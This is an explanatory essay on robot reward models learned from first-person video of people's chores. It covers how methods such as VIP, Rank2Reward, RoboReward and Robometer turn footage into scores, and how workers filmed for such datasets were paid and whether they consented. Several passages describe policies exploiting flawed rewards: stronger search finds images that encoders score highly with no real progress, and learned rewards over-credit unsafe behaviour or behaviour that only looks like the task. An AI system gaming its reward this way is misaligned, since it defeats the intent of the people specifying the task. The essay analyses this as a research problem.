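# Learning rewards from video of everyday human activity: consent, bias, and whether habit is mistaken for intent

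## What is a reward learned from video, and in what sense does it hold values?

Reward learning from video is a method in robotics and machine learning. Researchers use recordings of people cooking, cleaning, folding laundry or doing other ordinary work to build a program that scores a machine's behaviour. The machine then practises until its scores go up. Much of the footage is egocentric video, filmed by a camera worn by the person doing the task, often on the head or in a pair of glasses.

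A small experiment at Carnegie Mellon University illustrates most of the parts of a reward learned from video. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) trained a robot arm to open a microwave. An operator first steered the arm through the task ten times. The arm then made a hundred attempts of its own over about an hour, and a program scored them by how closely the direction of the microwave's motion on camera matched a prediction. The prediction came from a model trained on clips of people opening microwaves. Verghese and Atkeson found the clips by searching the labels of two large collections of first-person video. Ego4D covers all kinds of tasks around the world, and EPIC-KITCHENS covers activity in household kitchens.

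They call the predicted motion the "preferences" of the people in the clips, but they also describe it more modestly as "how objects tend to move at each step in the task". Whether a tendency in the footage is good evidence of a preference is a hard question, and much of what is contentious about these systems depends on the answer.

### Rewards, policies and value functions

The score in that experiment is a reward: the number that training pushes a learning agent to make as large as possible. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning the agent tries things, collects rewards, and changes its policy so as to collect more. It does not chase the reward of the next instant alone. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, give the usual target, which is the expected size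 of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is typically a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

A value function estimates that same sum from a given situation onward. Reward and value often differ. When the gripper closes around the microwave's handle, the door has not moved yet, so Verghese and Atkeson's program gives little or no reward. The situation still has a high value because the next step, pulling the door open, would bring a large reward. "Value" in this usage means a forecast of reward, so an agent could have an accurate value function for any goal, whether opening microwaves or smashing crockery.

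Engineers traditionally wrote the reward by hand for each task. A reward model is a program trained to produce the reward from images or video, usually along with a statement of the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 such methods and warn that models sharing this name can output different quantities. One model outputs the probability that the task is done, another outputs the share of it completed, and another outputs which of two attempts was better. All of these can be used for training, but they can disagree about a robot that works fast and sloppily.

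Inverse reinforcement learning is an older way of getting rewards from behaviour. It reverses the usual problem by starting from what somebody does and finding a reward that the behaviour would serve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* states the problem as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior", though what people do in a kitchen is rarely optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used driving as an example. Drivers trade off several aims, and it is hard to write down how much weight each one gets. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that an expert driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, and learned the task from the driver's behaviour.

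Under that assumption, the demonstrator's behaviour can inform the weights, but somebody else has already chosen the features. If their list leaves out passenger comfort, demonstrations of considerate driving will not add it.

Learning rewards from household video is a looser form of inverse reinforcement learning, which, as Verghese and Atkeson note, has mostly used expert demonstrations on the robot itself. Video from a stranger's kitchen shows a different body in a different room, and the person may not be an expert.

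### Why robotics turned to footage of people

Rewards are surprisingly hard to write. SAIL, Stanford's AI laboratory, gives the example of opening a cabinet. The reward has to increase as the arm approaches the handle, increase again when it grasps the handle, and then rise gradually as the door opens. The engineer has to balance these parts so that the robot does not just hover near the handle. The same reward must also work on other cabinets. People could in principle score every moment of every recording by hand, but doing so for all the tasks a home robot might face would be daunting.

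Data from robots is also scarce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that someone has to own the robot, set up the scene, steer the arm through the task, and then repeat the process. McCarthy and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which robots with poor skills cannot safely gather the experience they need to improve.

People, meanwhile, open cabinets all day, and a lot of it is on film. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, trained a reward model on EPIC-KITCHENS and counted 90,000 video segments and 20 million frames in it, with some 20,000 distinct written descriptions. Web video is larger still and covers chores that no robot dataset includes. (How the footage reached the researchers, and whether the people in it agreed, is a separate matter.)

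A recording lacks almost everything a robot needs to act. It contains no motor commands, and images cannot fully determine force, so wiping a table lightly may look much like scrubbing it. McCarthy and colleagues add that raw video does not include goals, rewards, or markers for where an attempt ends. It also does not separate what the person caused from what would have happened anyway.

The missing reward is the gap that matters for the question of values. A video of a woman drying a plate contains no score, so someone has to choose a rule that turns the recording into numbers. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) state their rule explicitly in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained a model called VIP on about 72,000 short clips from Ego4D, treated the final frame of each training excerpt as the goal, and assigned a reward of 0 to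 that frame and −1 to every other frame. The people who wore the cameras did not assign these rewards. The justification is that human videos "naturally contain goal-directed behavior", which is plausible for a few seconds of someone opening a microwave but less so for an afternoon of pottering about.

### Three uses of the same recordings

Some robots that learn from human video copy the movements, which they can do without learning a reward. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes two systems of this kind, EgoMimic and EgoVLA, which train a policy on human recordings and add some robot demonstrations. In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use no robot data, only half an hour of human video per task.

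Others use the footage to pretrain a visual encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Software can compare embeddings to measure how far apart two images are. R3M, an encoder trained on Ego4D, is a standard example. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model learns to predict both what the camera will show next and what actions a robot should take. A visual encoder helps a robot interpret images but does not by itself rank one result above another.

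The categories overlap. VIP is an encoder, but it also supplies a reward, because the distance between its encodings of the current image and a picture of the finished task can measure how much is left to do.

All of these routes can carry something over from the people on film. For example, a policy that copies hand movements will copy hasty ones. A reward has a different kind of influence, because it ranks outcomes and training then searches for whatever ranks highest. That search may produce behaviour that no one filmed and no one would approve of. Rewards also transfer well to new settings. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The old policy may be useless for a different arm in a different kitchen, but the old reward can still train a new policy there, and any flaws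 in the reward will carry over.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the system optimises for the score. Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to be more accurate when it is under more optimisation pressure. Picking the best of five finished attempts requires little accuracy, but a policy adjusted to the score over thousands of rounds has many chances to find behaviour that the score wrongly rates highly.

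The reward is only part of what shapes a robot's behavior, and learning one may not be the best use of the video. In the microwave experiment, the ten steered demonstrations fixed a base policy, and the reward could only train corrections of limited size to it, so the way the arm opens a door depends a good deal on the person who steered it. McCarthy and colleagues think accurate rewards may be easier to learn from video alone than policies are, since a reward often doesn't need information about forces, but they still recommend that the field concentrate on policies and on models of how the world moves. The reward is still the place to look for values because of what it does in training.

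### What "values" might mean here

Someone who says such a reward encodes values could mean the value function, standards of good work, or social and moral values. These claims are very different, but the technical vocabulary makes them easy to confuse.

VIP does learn a value function, but nobody involved needs to have had an opinion about right and wrong. Its training objective makes the value of a frame reflect roughly how many steps remain before the goal, so a high value means "nearly at the end of the clip". The values therefore depend on the pace of the people filmed. Verghese and Atkeson observe that when somebody hesitates halfway through a task, this lowers this kind of score for every moment before the hesitation. Annotators also influence the values, even where the method needs no written labels, because whoever sets the start and end of a clip decides what counts as finished.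 The designers choose the reward of −1 for each step before the goal and the discount factor, which was 0.98 for VIP.

Standards of good work are what a householder would care about, namely that the robot is careful, safe and reasonably tidy. A rough test for care is to compare how the reward model scores two attempts that both open the same door, one gently and one violently. If it reliably scores the gentle attempt higher, it holds a standard of care in the only sense a function can. A model that scores them the same lacks that standard, even if the people in its training clips were careful.

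There is some reason to worry about the result of such a test. Liang and colleagues cite work with a real robot in which learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only looked like the task, both of which human judges rejected. A standard of care would have to come from people involved in making the reward. The people filmed could supply it, if they were careful and their care was visible. Annotators could too, but a label such as "open microwave" describes what was done and not how well, so a search for that label also returns clips of slammed doors. Some datasets include grades, which reflect the standards of whoever wrote the grading scale and whoever applied it. Designers limit which standards the reward can reflect by deciding what the program measures. For example, a score based on the visible motion of objects doesn't include grip strength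 or noise.

The most ambitious interpretation is that a learned reward holds social and moral values, and it has the least support. Such values would include who ought to do the housework, what in a home is private, how much waste is acceptable, and who should yield when two people want to use the kitchen. The builders of these systems had a different aim, which for VIP was to capture "a general notion of goal-directed task progress", so there is little reason to expect a reward for opening a microwave to contain a view of justice.

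Such values can still affect the score without anyone intending it. The people filmed have their own arrangements about who cooks and what gets thrown away, and the results appear in the footage as simply how the task is done. Annotators choose words like "clean" or "mess", which are not neutral everywhere. Designers choose which chores are worth automating and, less visibly, what the reward will ignore. For example, if waking the baby doesn't lower the score, training won't teach an agent to avoid it, and a policy that wakes the baby but finishes two seconds sooner may well score higher.

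The sources are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because the reward combines them into one number. Suppose a robot trained on such a reward is brisk to the point of rudeness. The people in the clips may have been in a hurry. An annotator may have ended each clip when the door came open, cutting off the part where somebody closed it gently. Or everyone on film may have been unhurried, and the robot is brisk because a designer subtracted one point for every frame that passed.

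## How does a program turn footage of people into a score?

Programs score footage in several ways. Some score a robot by whether its video shows the same task as a video of a person. Some measure how far the current image is from a picture of the finished job. Others treat later moments of a recording as better than earlier ones, and the newest use a large pretrained model to judge. Each score depends partly on what the people in the footage did and partly on rules the designers chose.

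### Matching two videos of the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a program called DVD to look at two videos and output a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that both show the same task. The training videos come in threes. Two of them, a and a′, have the same task label, and the remaining one, b, has a different label. If R(x, y) is the program's output for videos x and y, training adjusts the program to make the average of this quantity small:

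−log R(a, a′) − log(1 − R(a, b))

Suppose DVD outputs 0.9 for the matching pair and 0.2 for the other pair. The loss is then about 0.33. If the two outputs were swapped, the loss would be about 3.9, so the program improves by moving its outputs towards 1 for matching videos and towards 0 for mismatched ones.

Most of the videos came from Something-Something-V2, a crowd-sourced collection of 220,837 clips in which people perform 174 basic actions, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. Chen and colleagues did not train on YouTube videos, although the title's "in the wild" suggests them and the paper mentions YouTube as the kind of source they have in mind. They used clips of up to 15 of the actions and added 120 robot demonstrations for each of three tasks. Robot clips were far scarcer than human ones but made up about half of each training batch, so DVD often had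 to match a robot clip with a human one.

To use the finished program, somebody gives the robot one video of a person doing the job. A separate model predicts what the robot's camera would see during each of many possible sequences of movements. DVD scores each predicted video by comparing it with the person's video, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues report that adding human clips raised task success by 15 to 20 percentage points over a version trained on robot clips alone. More human footage was not always better. On simulated tasks absent from the training data, the success rate was 33% with robot clips only, 55% with clips of nine human actions added, and 46% with twelve. A real robot arm, facing an unfamiliar toy kitchen, closed the door in 5 of 20 attempts without human clips and in 13 of 20 with clips of six human actions. Twenty attempts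 is a small sample, but a second task on the same arm showed a similar gain.

DVD learns to tolerate variety because the people in its training videos have different hands, rooms and drawers. Its designers decide what counts as the same task through the labels they use. Under the label "closing something", the loss falls when DVD scores a slammed door and a gently closed door as a match, so training tends to erase the difference between them. If someone then shows the robot how to close a door quietly, the robot could well slam it, since both ways of closing the door match the demonstration about equally.

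DVD also needed a label on every clip and a new demonstration video for each task, but later methods dropped one or both requirements. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward models that track how far a task has advanced, finds that most such models now take the goal as a sentence.

### Measuring the distance to a finished picture

VIP, the encoder that doubles as a reward, learns from video without any labels. Ma and colleagues started by treating the people in Ego4D as agents who are trying to reach the last image of their clip. Reinforcement learning could in principle recover a policy for such an agent, but only if the footage recorded the actions people took, and it doesn't. The same optimisation problem has a second form, called its dual, which mentions only images and a value function. A program can therefore work on the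 dual with nothing but video. (The derivation assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.)

The dual still needs a reward, and this is where the designers' 0 for the goal frame and −1 for every other frame come in. As a formula:

r(o, g) = 1[o = g] − 1

Here o is the current image, g is the goal image, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two are the same and 0 otherwise.

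The excerpt that supplies the goal frame can begin and end anywhere in a clip. If it ends while a man is reaching for a kettle, the image of his outstretched arm becomes the goal, whatever he meant to do with the kettle.

Under this reward, a frame k steps before the goal has the value

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

With VIP's discount factor of 0.98, the value is about −9.1 ten steps before the goal and about −32 fifty steps before it, and it never falls below −50.

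VIP does not store this value as a separate output. It turns each image o into an embedding φ(o), and training arranges the embeddings so that the distance between two of them can stand in for it:

S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

S is minus the distance to the goal, so its highest possible value is 0. Training reduces the distance between the first and last frames of an excerpt. It also pushes each frame's distance to the goal towards one step plus the discounted distance from the next frame, so early frames end up further from the goal than frames near the end.

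A robot never receives the 0 and −1 used in training. Once the encoder is finished, an engineer supplies a photograph of the completed task, and the reward for going from one camera image to the next is

R = S(next) − S(current)

This is simply the drop in distance. Suppose a robot makes three moves, and its camera images lie at distances of 5.0, 4.2, 4.5 and 1.0 from the photograph:

| Move | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
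|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Second | 4.2 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Third | 4.5 | 1.0 | +3.5 |

The rewards add up to 4.0, which is also 5.0 − 1.0. This holds for any route, because every image between the first and the last enters the sum twice with opposite signs:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀

Without discounting, then, the total depends only on the first and last images. Suppose one robot carries a bowl to a shelf and sets it down, while another throws the bowl and it happens to land upright in the same spot. If both robots have the same first and last images, they earn the same total. How a robot moved the bowl affects the total only if it leaves a visible trace in the last image, such as a crack in the bowl.

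Discounting makes the route matter, but not in a way that helps the bowl. At γ = 0.98, the three rewards above are worth about 3.87, while a robot that covered the whole distance in its first move and then stood still would get the full 4.0. The discounted total is higher when the robot gets close to the goal early, so it slightly rewards speed but does not reward care. The reward for speed comes from the designers' use of discounting, not from the footage.

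The reward for each step can also be used on its own. For their experiments on a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations of each task and trained a policy to copy them. They weighted each recorded movement by exp(τR), where τ sets how strongly the reward counts. With τ at 1, the three moves in the example would have weights of about 2.2, 0.7 and 33, so the policy would learn mostly from the third. That move would get the same weight whether it was a deft placement or a lucky grab.

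With the weighting, the arm folded a towel in 90% of its ten attempts, compared with 20% when every recorded movement counted equally. For placing a melon, the success rates were 60% and 10%.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP and other encoders on twelve simulated kitchen tasks, using a search procedure to look for movements with high rewards. When they gave the search more computing power, VIP's success rate rose from about 30% to about 44%, while the success rates of other encoders often fell. The stronger search was better at finding images that those encoders scored highly even though the task was no closer to completion.

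VIP learns three things from the people in Ego4D: the order in which things happened, how long they took, and what kitchens and workshops look like along the way. The designers supply everything else except the goal photograph, which someone takes later for a job that may appear nowhere in the footage.

Since then, sentences have partly replaced photographs as a way to specify the goal, for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues note that a goal image captures physical details that are hard to put into words, but somebody has to prepare it, and moving the camera or the furniture can make the comparison unreliable. A sentence needs something else to connect its words to what the finished job looks like, usually a model already trained on a great deal of other people's footage.

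### Treating later frames as better

VIP relies on elapsed time through its count of steps. Other methods build the reward on time more openly. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, assume that a good demonstration always moves towards its goal, so a later frame must show more progress than an earlier one. Their program gives every frame a score u. For a later frame i and an earlier frame j from the same video, it computes the probability that i is the better of the two:

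exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

If the scores are 2 and 0, the probability is about 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which chatbot developers also use to turn people's choices between two answers into a reward. Rank2Reward uses time stamps instead of people's choices.

Ranking determines the order of the frames' scores but not the size of the gaps between them. A frame of boiling water has to score higher than a frame of somebody filling the kettle, but the labels don't specify how much higher. A slow cook and a fast cook can therefore produce much the same ranking, so this kind of reward depends less on people's pace than VIP's does.

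The ranking program is trained only on frames from good demonstrations, so its scores for anything else are unreliable. This becomes a problem once a robot starts to practise. When Yang and colleagues plotted the scores across a simulated maze, they found high values in areas that no demonstration had entered. A policy trained on ranking alone would steer the robot toward those areas.

Their remedy was a second program that learns to distinguish the demonstrators' frames from the robot's own. The combined reward is

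log p + α[log D − log(1 − D)]

where p is the probability that the current frame shows more progress than the first frame, D is the probability that the frame came from a demonstration, and α sets the balance. The first part rewards progress and the second part rewards looking like the demonstrators. More of their manner can get through in the second part, because anything that makes their frames recognisable raises D. Unfortunately that includes the wallpaper: Yang and colleagues list sensitivity to changes in the background among the method's limitations.

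A real robot arm trained this way learned six tabletop tasks, including sweeping and opening a drawer, each in less than two hours of practice. The demonstration videos were made for those tasks, not taken from household footage. For household footage, Yang and colleagues trained a version on 20,000 segments of Ego4D, using the last frame of each clip as the goal, and plotted its output on four held-out clips. The reward generally rose when the goal came from the same clip, but did not rise steadily when it came from another clip. That is encouraging, but no robot learned anything from this version.

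PROGRESSOR supplies the missing robot experiment. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a reward model on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS. Their model sees a starting frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g, and learns to predict a progress label, which is a number from 0 to 1 saying how far the task has advanced:

(j − i) / (g − i)

In an excerpt that runs from frame 100 to frame 300, PROGRESSOR labels frame 150 as 0.25 because it is a quarter of the way through. The label is the same whether the cook has already done the hard part or has been looking for a spoon. Rank2Reward ranks frames without fixing the intervals between them, so it depends less than PROGRESSOR on the pace of the people filmed.

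The model outputs an estimate of progress and its uncertainty, and the reward is the estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty. Ayalew and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm with 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks. Half of the demonstrations were failures in which, for example, the gripper missed the drawer handle by a few centimetres. They weighted the recorded movements by reward, much as in the VIP experiments. PROGRESSOR's weights gave a higher average success rate than VIP's, even after Ayalew and colleagues retrained VIP on the same kitchen footage. For short tabletop tasks, then, a label computed from elapsed time can be good enough to separate useful movements from useless ones.

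Ayalew and colleagues added a correction called push-back for learning by trial and error. Whenever the model estimates how much progress a frame of the robot's own footage shows, training moves that estimate towards 0.9 times its current value. This assumes that the robot's attempts deserve less credit than the expert's, which is sensible at first, when the robot mostly flails about. On a simulated reaching task, the robot learned the task early and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction had begun to penalise behaviour very close to the expert's.

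They also name the assumption of steady progress as a limitation, since it may not suit every task. It fits poorly with tasks that involve undoing something or repeating a cycle. Verghese and Atkeson's reward for opening a microwave avoids the assumption by tracking the motion of objects, but most of the field turned instead to models with broader training.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model is trained on images or video together with text, so a program can use it to compare camera footage with a written instruction. Robotics researchers can use this comparison as a reward without collecting examples of each new task. However, much of what the reward contains was fixed when the model was trained, before they began using it.

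*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing video-and-text encoder without retraining it. Other researchers had trained the encoder on HowTo100M, a scraped collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, with written descriptions. The collection contains no footage of robots at work. RoboCLIP samples 32 frames from the recording of a robot's whole attempt and encodes them, then encodes a description such as "robot closing green drawer" in the same way. The reward is 0 until the attempt ends. It then equals the scalar product of the two embeddings, which is larger when the video and the description match better. A single video of a person doing the task can replace the description.

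In simulated tests, robots trained on this score did two to three times as well as robots trained with competing imitation methods, before any further training on the true reward. The encoder receives the middle of the attempt as well as its end, so the score could in principle respond to how the robot worked, which VIP's undiscounted total cannot. But nothing in the method makes it respond to quality. The people in HowTo100M linked words to movements, and the designers chose to count a close match as good performance. An attempt that resembles a typical clip of somebody closing a drawer will tend to score well even if that clip shows the job done badly.

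Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, scored videos by questioning a model instead of by matching. Their method, GVL, gives Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro a task description and 30 frames from a video, and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers for every video, good or bad. So they shuffled all the frames except the first, which stays in place because without it a video running backwards could look just as plausible. Shuffling forced the answers to depend on the content of the frames, and the estimates improved a great deal.

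Human video has a small, optional role in GVL. A user can put a few shuffled clips of people into the prompt, with the correct percentages attached, and these examples improve the estimates for robots.

GVL is not trained on progress labels, but its evaluation treats elapsed time as progress. Ma, Hejna and colleagues define the correct value of frame t in an expert video of T frames as t/T, and measure success by whether the model's percentages put the frames back in chronological order. This definition would penalize a model for holding its estimate flat during a long pause, though the model would arguably be right.

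TOPReward, from 2026, needs even less. It gives an unmodified open model, Qwen3-VL, the robot's video and a yes-or-no question about whether the video completes the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word "true", so the model doesn't need to write an answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about −0.69, and 0.9 gives about −0.11. Zhang and colleagues consider scores from unmodified models closer to a general hunch about meaning than to a calibrated measure of progress.

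A comparison in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) supports them. The team collected robot videos in six scenes that no tested model had trained on, and checked whether each model could rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, GVL, running on a newer model than Gemini-1.5-Pro, scored 0.19 and TOPReward scored 0.13. RoboReward and Robometer, which had been further trained for the purpose, scored about 0.5 and 0.64. The team had an interest in the outcome because Robometer is their own model, but the gap between the models with this further training and those without it is wide.

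### Training the judge: RoboReward and Robometer

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Each of the 45,072 training examples pairs a robot video with an instruction and a score. Some examples come from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues gave every original demonstration in it a 5, on the grounds that a demonstration is by definition a success. The rest come from RoboArena, where human evaluators had already scored successful and failed attempts out of 100.

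A model trained mostly on examples scored 5 would learn to give 5s. To get low-scoring examples without filming new failures, Lee and colleagues kept the successful videos and changed the instructions. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, another language model proposes instructions that the video would fail to satisfy. The video would score 1 for "clean the pot" and get partial credit for "put the pepper on a shelf", because the robot did at least move the pepper. They also cut successful videos short so that the task is left half-finished. A vision-language model then checks each new example and discards those whose score doesn't fit the rubric.

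RoboReward's rubric is the most explicit statement of standards in any of these methods. A 5 means "The final state satisfies all the requirements", and a 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement. Every grade describes the final state. Although RoboReward can process the whole video, its rubric scores a bowl that lands on the shelf by where it ends up, much as VIP's undiscounted total does.

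RoboReward's additional training does not directly use household footage. The people behind its videos are mostly robot operators, and its scores reflect the judgments of RoboArena's evaluators and the people who wrote the rubric. Any influence from cooks and cleaners comes through footage Qwen3-VL had already learned from. The reward is still useful. A real arm that began with a 10% success rate at opening a drawer reached 80% by practising with RoboReward's scores, compared with 90% when a person judged each attempt. For moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the rate rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with the human judge.

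Robometer brings household video back in. Its training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as human videos from EPIC-KITCHENS and other datasets. The starting point is again a version of Qwen3-VL, and training combines three objectives:

- For successful recordings, the model predicts progress at each frame, and the label is t/T, the same share of elapsed time that GVL's evaluation uses.
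- It also predicts whether the task is complete. The label is "no" for every frame but the last.
- Given two recordings and an instruction, it predicts which recording carries out the instruction better.

The comparisons are used because t/T does not measure progress in a failed attempt. A robot that drops the cup halfway through has not made steady progress to the end, but it has clearly done worse than one that delivered the cup. In some pairs, a successful recording ranks above a failed one. In others, a recording of the right task ranks above one of the wrong task, or a recording ranks above a copy of itself in which part of the action runs backwards. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues call the model's output on these pairs a preference, but they generate the answers automatically, without asking people which recording they prefer.

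With progress labels alone, the model scored 0.31 on ranking attempts in the six new scenes. Adding the comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. This suggests that a model learns little about what failure looks like from footage of people succeeding, which is most of what household datasets contain.

Robometer also shows how much small choices in preparing the data matter. Some operators kept recording for a while after finishing the task, which would have taught the model that a completed task was only nearly complete. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore looked at ten recordings from each source to decide where the task ends. They also cut every recording to eight frames for the comparisons, so that the model could not judge quality by length.

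Newer reward models have followed, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) already cites one from July and one from August. Since 2021, labels have generally become cheaper, and it has become harder to trace what particular people contributed. Zhang and colleagues observe that human annotators can notice problems such as an unstable grasp or unacceptable contact, which are difficult to infer from time alone. Automatic labels scale much better, but they omit those judgments unless a designer adds them.

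In the table below, "recruited" footage is video that people agreed to record for a dataset, and "scraped" footage is video copied from websites without asking the people in it.

| Method | Footage used | Scraped or recruited | What is learned | What is stipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (2021) | Something-Something-V2, plus robot clips | Recruited | Which videos show the same task | The task labels |
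| VIP (2022) | Ego4D | Recruited | Distance to a goal image, based on steps remaining | Last frame as goal; −1 per step; the discount |
| RoboCLIP (2023) | HowTo100M, through its encoder | Scraped | Which movements go with which words | A close match counts as success |
| Rank2Reward (2024) | Task demonstrations; Ego4D in a trial without a robot | Recruited (Ego4D) | The order of frames; resemblance to demonstrators | Later is better |
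| GVL (2024) | Gemini's training data; optional human clips in the prompt | Unknown | No new training | The question; elapsed time as the test |
| PROGRESSOR (2025) | EPIC-KITCHENS | Recruited | Progress between two images | Progress equals share of elapsed time |
| TOPReward (2026) | Qwen3-VL's training data | Unknown | No new training | The question; the probability of "true" as reward |
| RoboReward (2026) | Robot videos, on top of Qwen3-VL | Unknown for Qwen3-VL | Marks from 1 to 5 | A rubric about the final state; invented failures |
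| Robometer (2026) | Robot videos and human video such as EPIC-KITCHENS, on top of Qwen3-VL | Recruited (EPIC-KITCHENS); unknown for Qwen3-VL | Progress, completion and which attempt is better | Elapsed time as progress; automatic comparisons |

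## Where does the footage come from, and did the people in it agree?

People end up in these datasets in different ways. Some uploaded a video to YouTube years ago and have never heard of the dataset. Others filmed set actions for a small fee, recorded their own cooking for a university, or wore a camera because a supervisor handed it to them. "Recruited" footage can therefore come from anyone from volunteers who signed a consent form approved by an ethics board to factory workers who were told to wear a camera.

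### From YouTube clips to volunteers' kitchens

HowTo100M, the collection used to train RoboCLIP's encoder, was scraped from YouTube. In 2019 Antoine Miech and colleagues searched the site for instructional videos and cut about 1.2 million of them into 136 million captioned clips. Kinetics, which Google DeepMind released in 2017, consists of YouTube clips of about ten seconds each, sorted by action. The builders of these collections did not ask the people on screen for consent. Developers of commercial vision-language models disclose so little about the video they train on that outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the web.

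Crowd workers filmed other collections on request. For Charades, in 2016, Gunnar Sigurdsson and colleagues paid some workers to write short scripts of household life and others to act them out at home. Contributors to Something-Something received the name of an action and filmed themselves doing it with whatever objects they had. They knew they were making data, but someone who closes a drawer for the camera may have had no other reason to close it, so the footage is weaker evidence of how people live.

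EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D come closer to ordinary life. Volunteers for EPIC-KITCHENS wore head cameras in their own kitchens, and universities recruited Ego4D's participants under ethics review. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026), in *HubEgo-100K*, give the totals as 37 people in 45 kitchens for EPIC-KITCHENS and 931 people in nine countries for Ego4D. (Who these people were, and who was missing, is a matter for later.)

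DVD, VIP and PROGRESSOR all learned rewards from video of people who had agreed to record. Scraped footage more often enters through a pretrained component that researchers download, such as RoboCLIP's encoder or, possibly, the Qwen3-VL model underneath Robometer. So even if everyone in a researcher's own training set had agreed, she could still be using a model that learned from people who had not.

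### Paid to wear a camera

Since late 2025, companies have recorded far more first-person video than Ego4D's 3,670 hours. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* contains 100,405 hours of video of manual labour, filed by factory number and worker number. At the stated average of 7.06 hours per worker, that is about 14,000 people. The dataset's public description includes the camera's lens distortion, but not whether the workers agreed to be recorded, what they earned, or which country they were in.

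Other companies do describe an agreement. Amirian and colleagues, who work for the data company Hub Labs, collected 10,124 hours of footage from 12,227 people at work in their own workshops and homes. Hub Labs paid them, and each agreed that the recordings could be used to train AI and robotics systems. No institutional ethics board was involved. Lightwheel describes a broader agreement for *EgoSuite-Open100K*, in which participants gave informed consent to annotation, release and the uses the dataset's licence permits. These are the companies' own accounts, but a participant or a journalist could check them.

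Filming chores has also become gig work. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, opened a platform called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October they had uploaded 37.5 million clips, according to 易 (2026, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, "Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"). The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video within two years, involving up to 600,000 people. In San Francisco, Memories.ai recorded more than a million hours in the first month of its platform's trial, the company told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

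The advertised pay can be misleading. 易 tried a Chinese platform that advertised 45 yuan an hour, but the base rate was 20 yuan and the rest depended on daily bonuses. The platform pays only for footage that passes review. Half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores earned less than 10 yuan, before deducting camera rental of at least 19 yuan a day. Reviewers reject clips in which the movements are irregular or the task is incomplete, so people have a reason to act more neatly on camera than they usually would.

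Much of this footage is used to train policies. Nvidia, for example, pretrained its robot model GR00T 2 on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video. The same recordings could also train a reward, since methods like VIP need only video.

### What a worker in Karur did not know

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where she has worked for ten years and earns $90 a month. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), Diaa Hadid describes three men handing cameras and smart glasses to the factory's workers. Kirubakaran learned from NPR that the recordings of her hands were meant to help train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said, although it was the third time someone had told her to wear a recording device.

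Kirubakaran could consent to the recording only if she knew what it was for, could refuse without suffering for it, and could withdraw later. She did not know what it was for, so she could neither refuse that use nor withdraw from it. Even if she had known, it is doubtful that she was free to refuse, because the cameras were being handed out at her employer's factory and, as she said, "I only know how to do this job."

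Workers who need the wage may still care what the footage is for. The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers from two garment factories who wore cameras supplied by a startup called Egolab.AI in the spring of 2026. Staff at one factory told them that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders. A manager there said that senior management had not explained the purpose to the human resources department either, so the department told workers the footage was for training future staff. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at the other factory, near Delhi, said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot.

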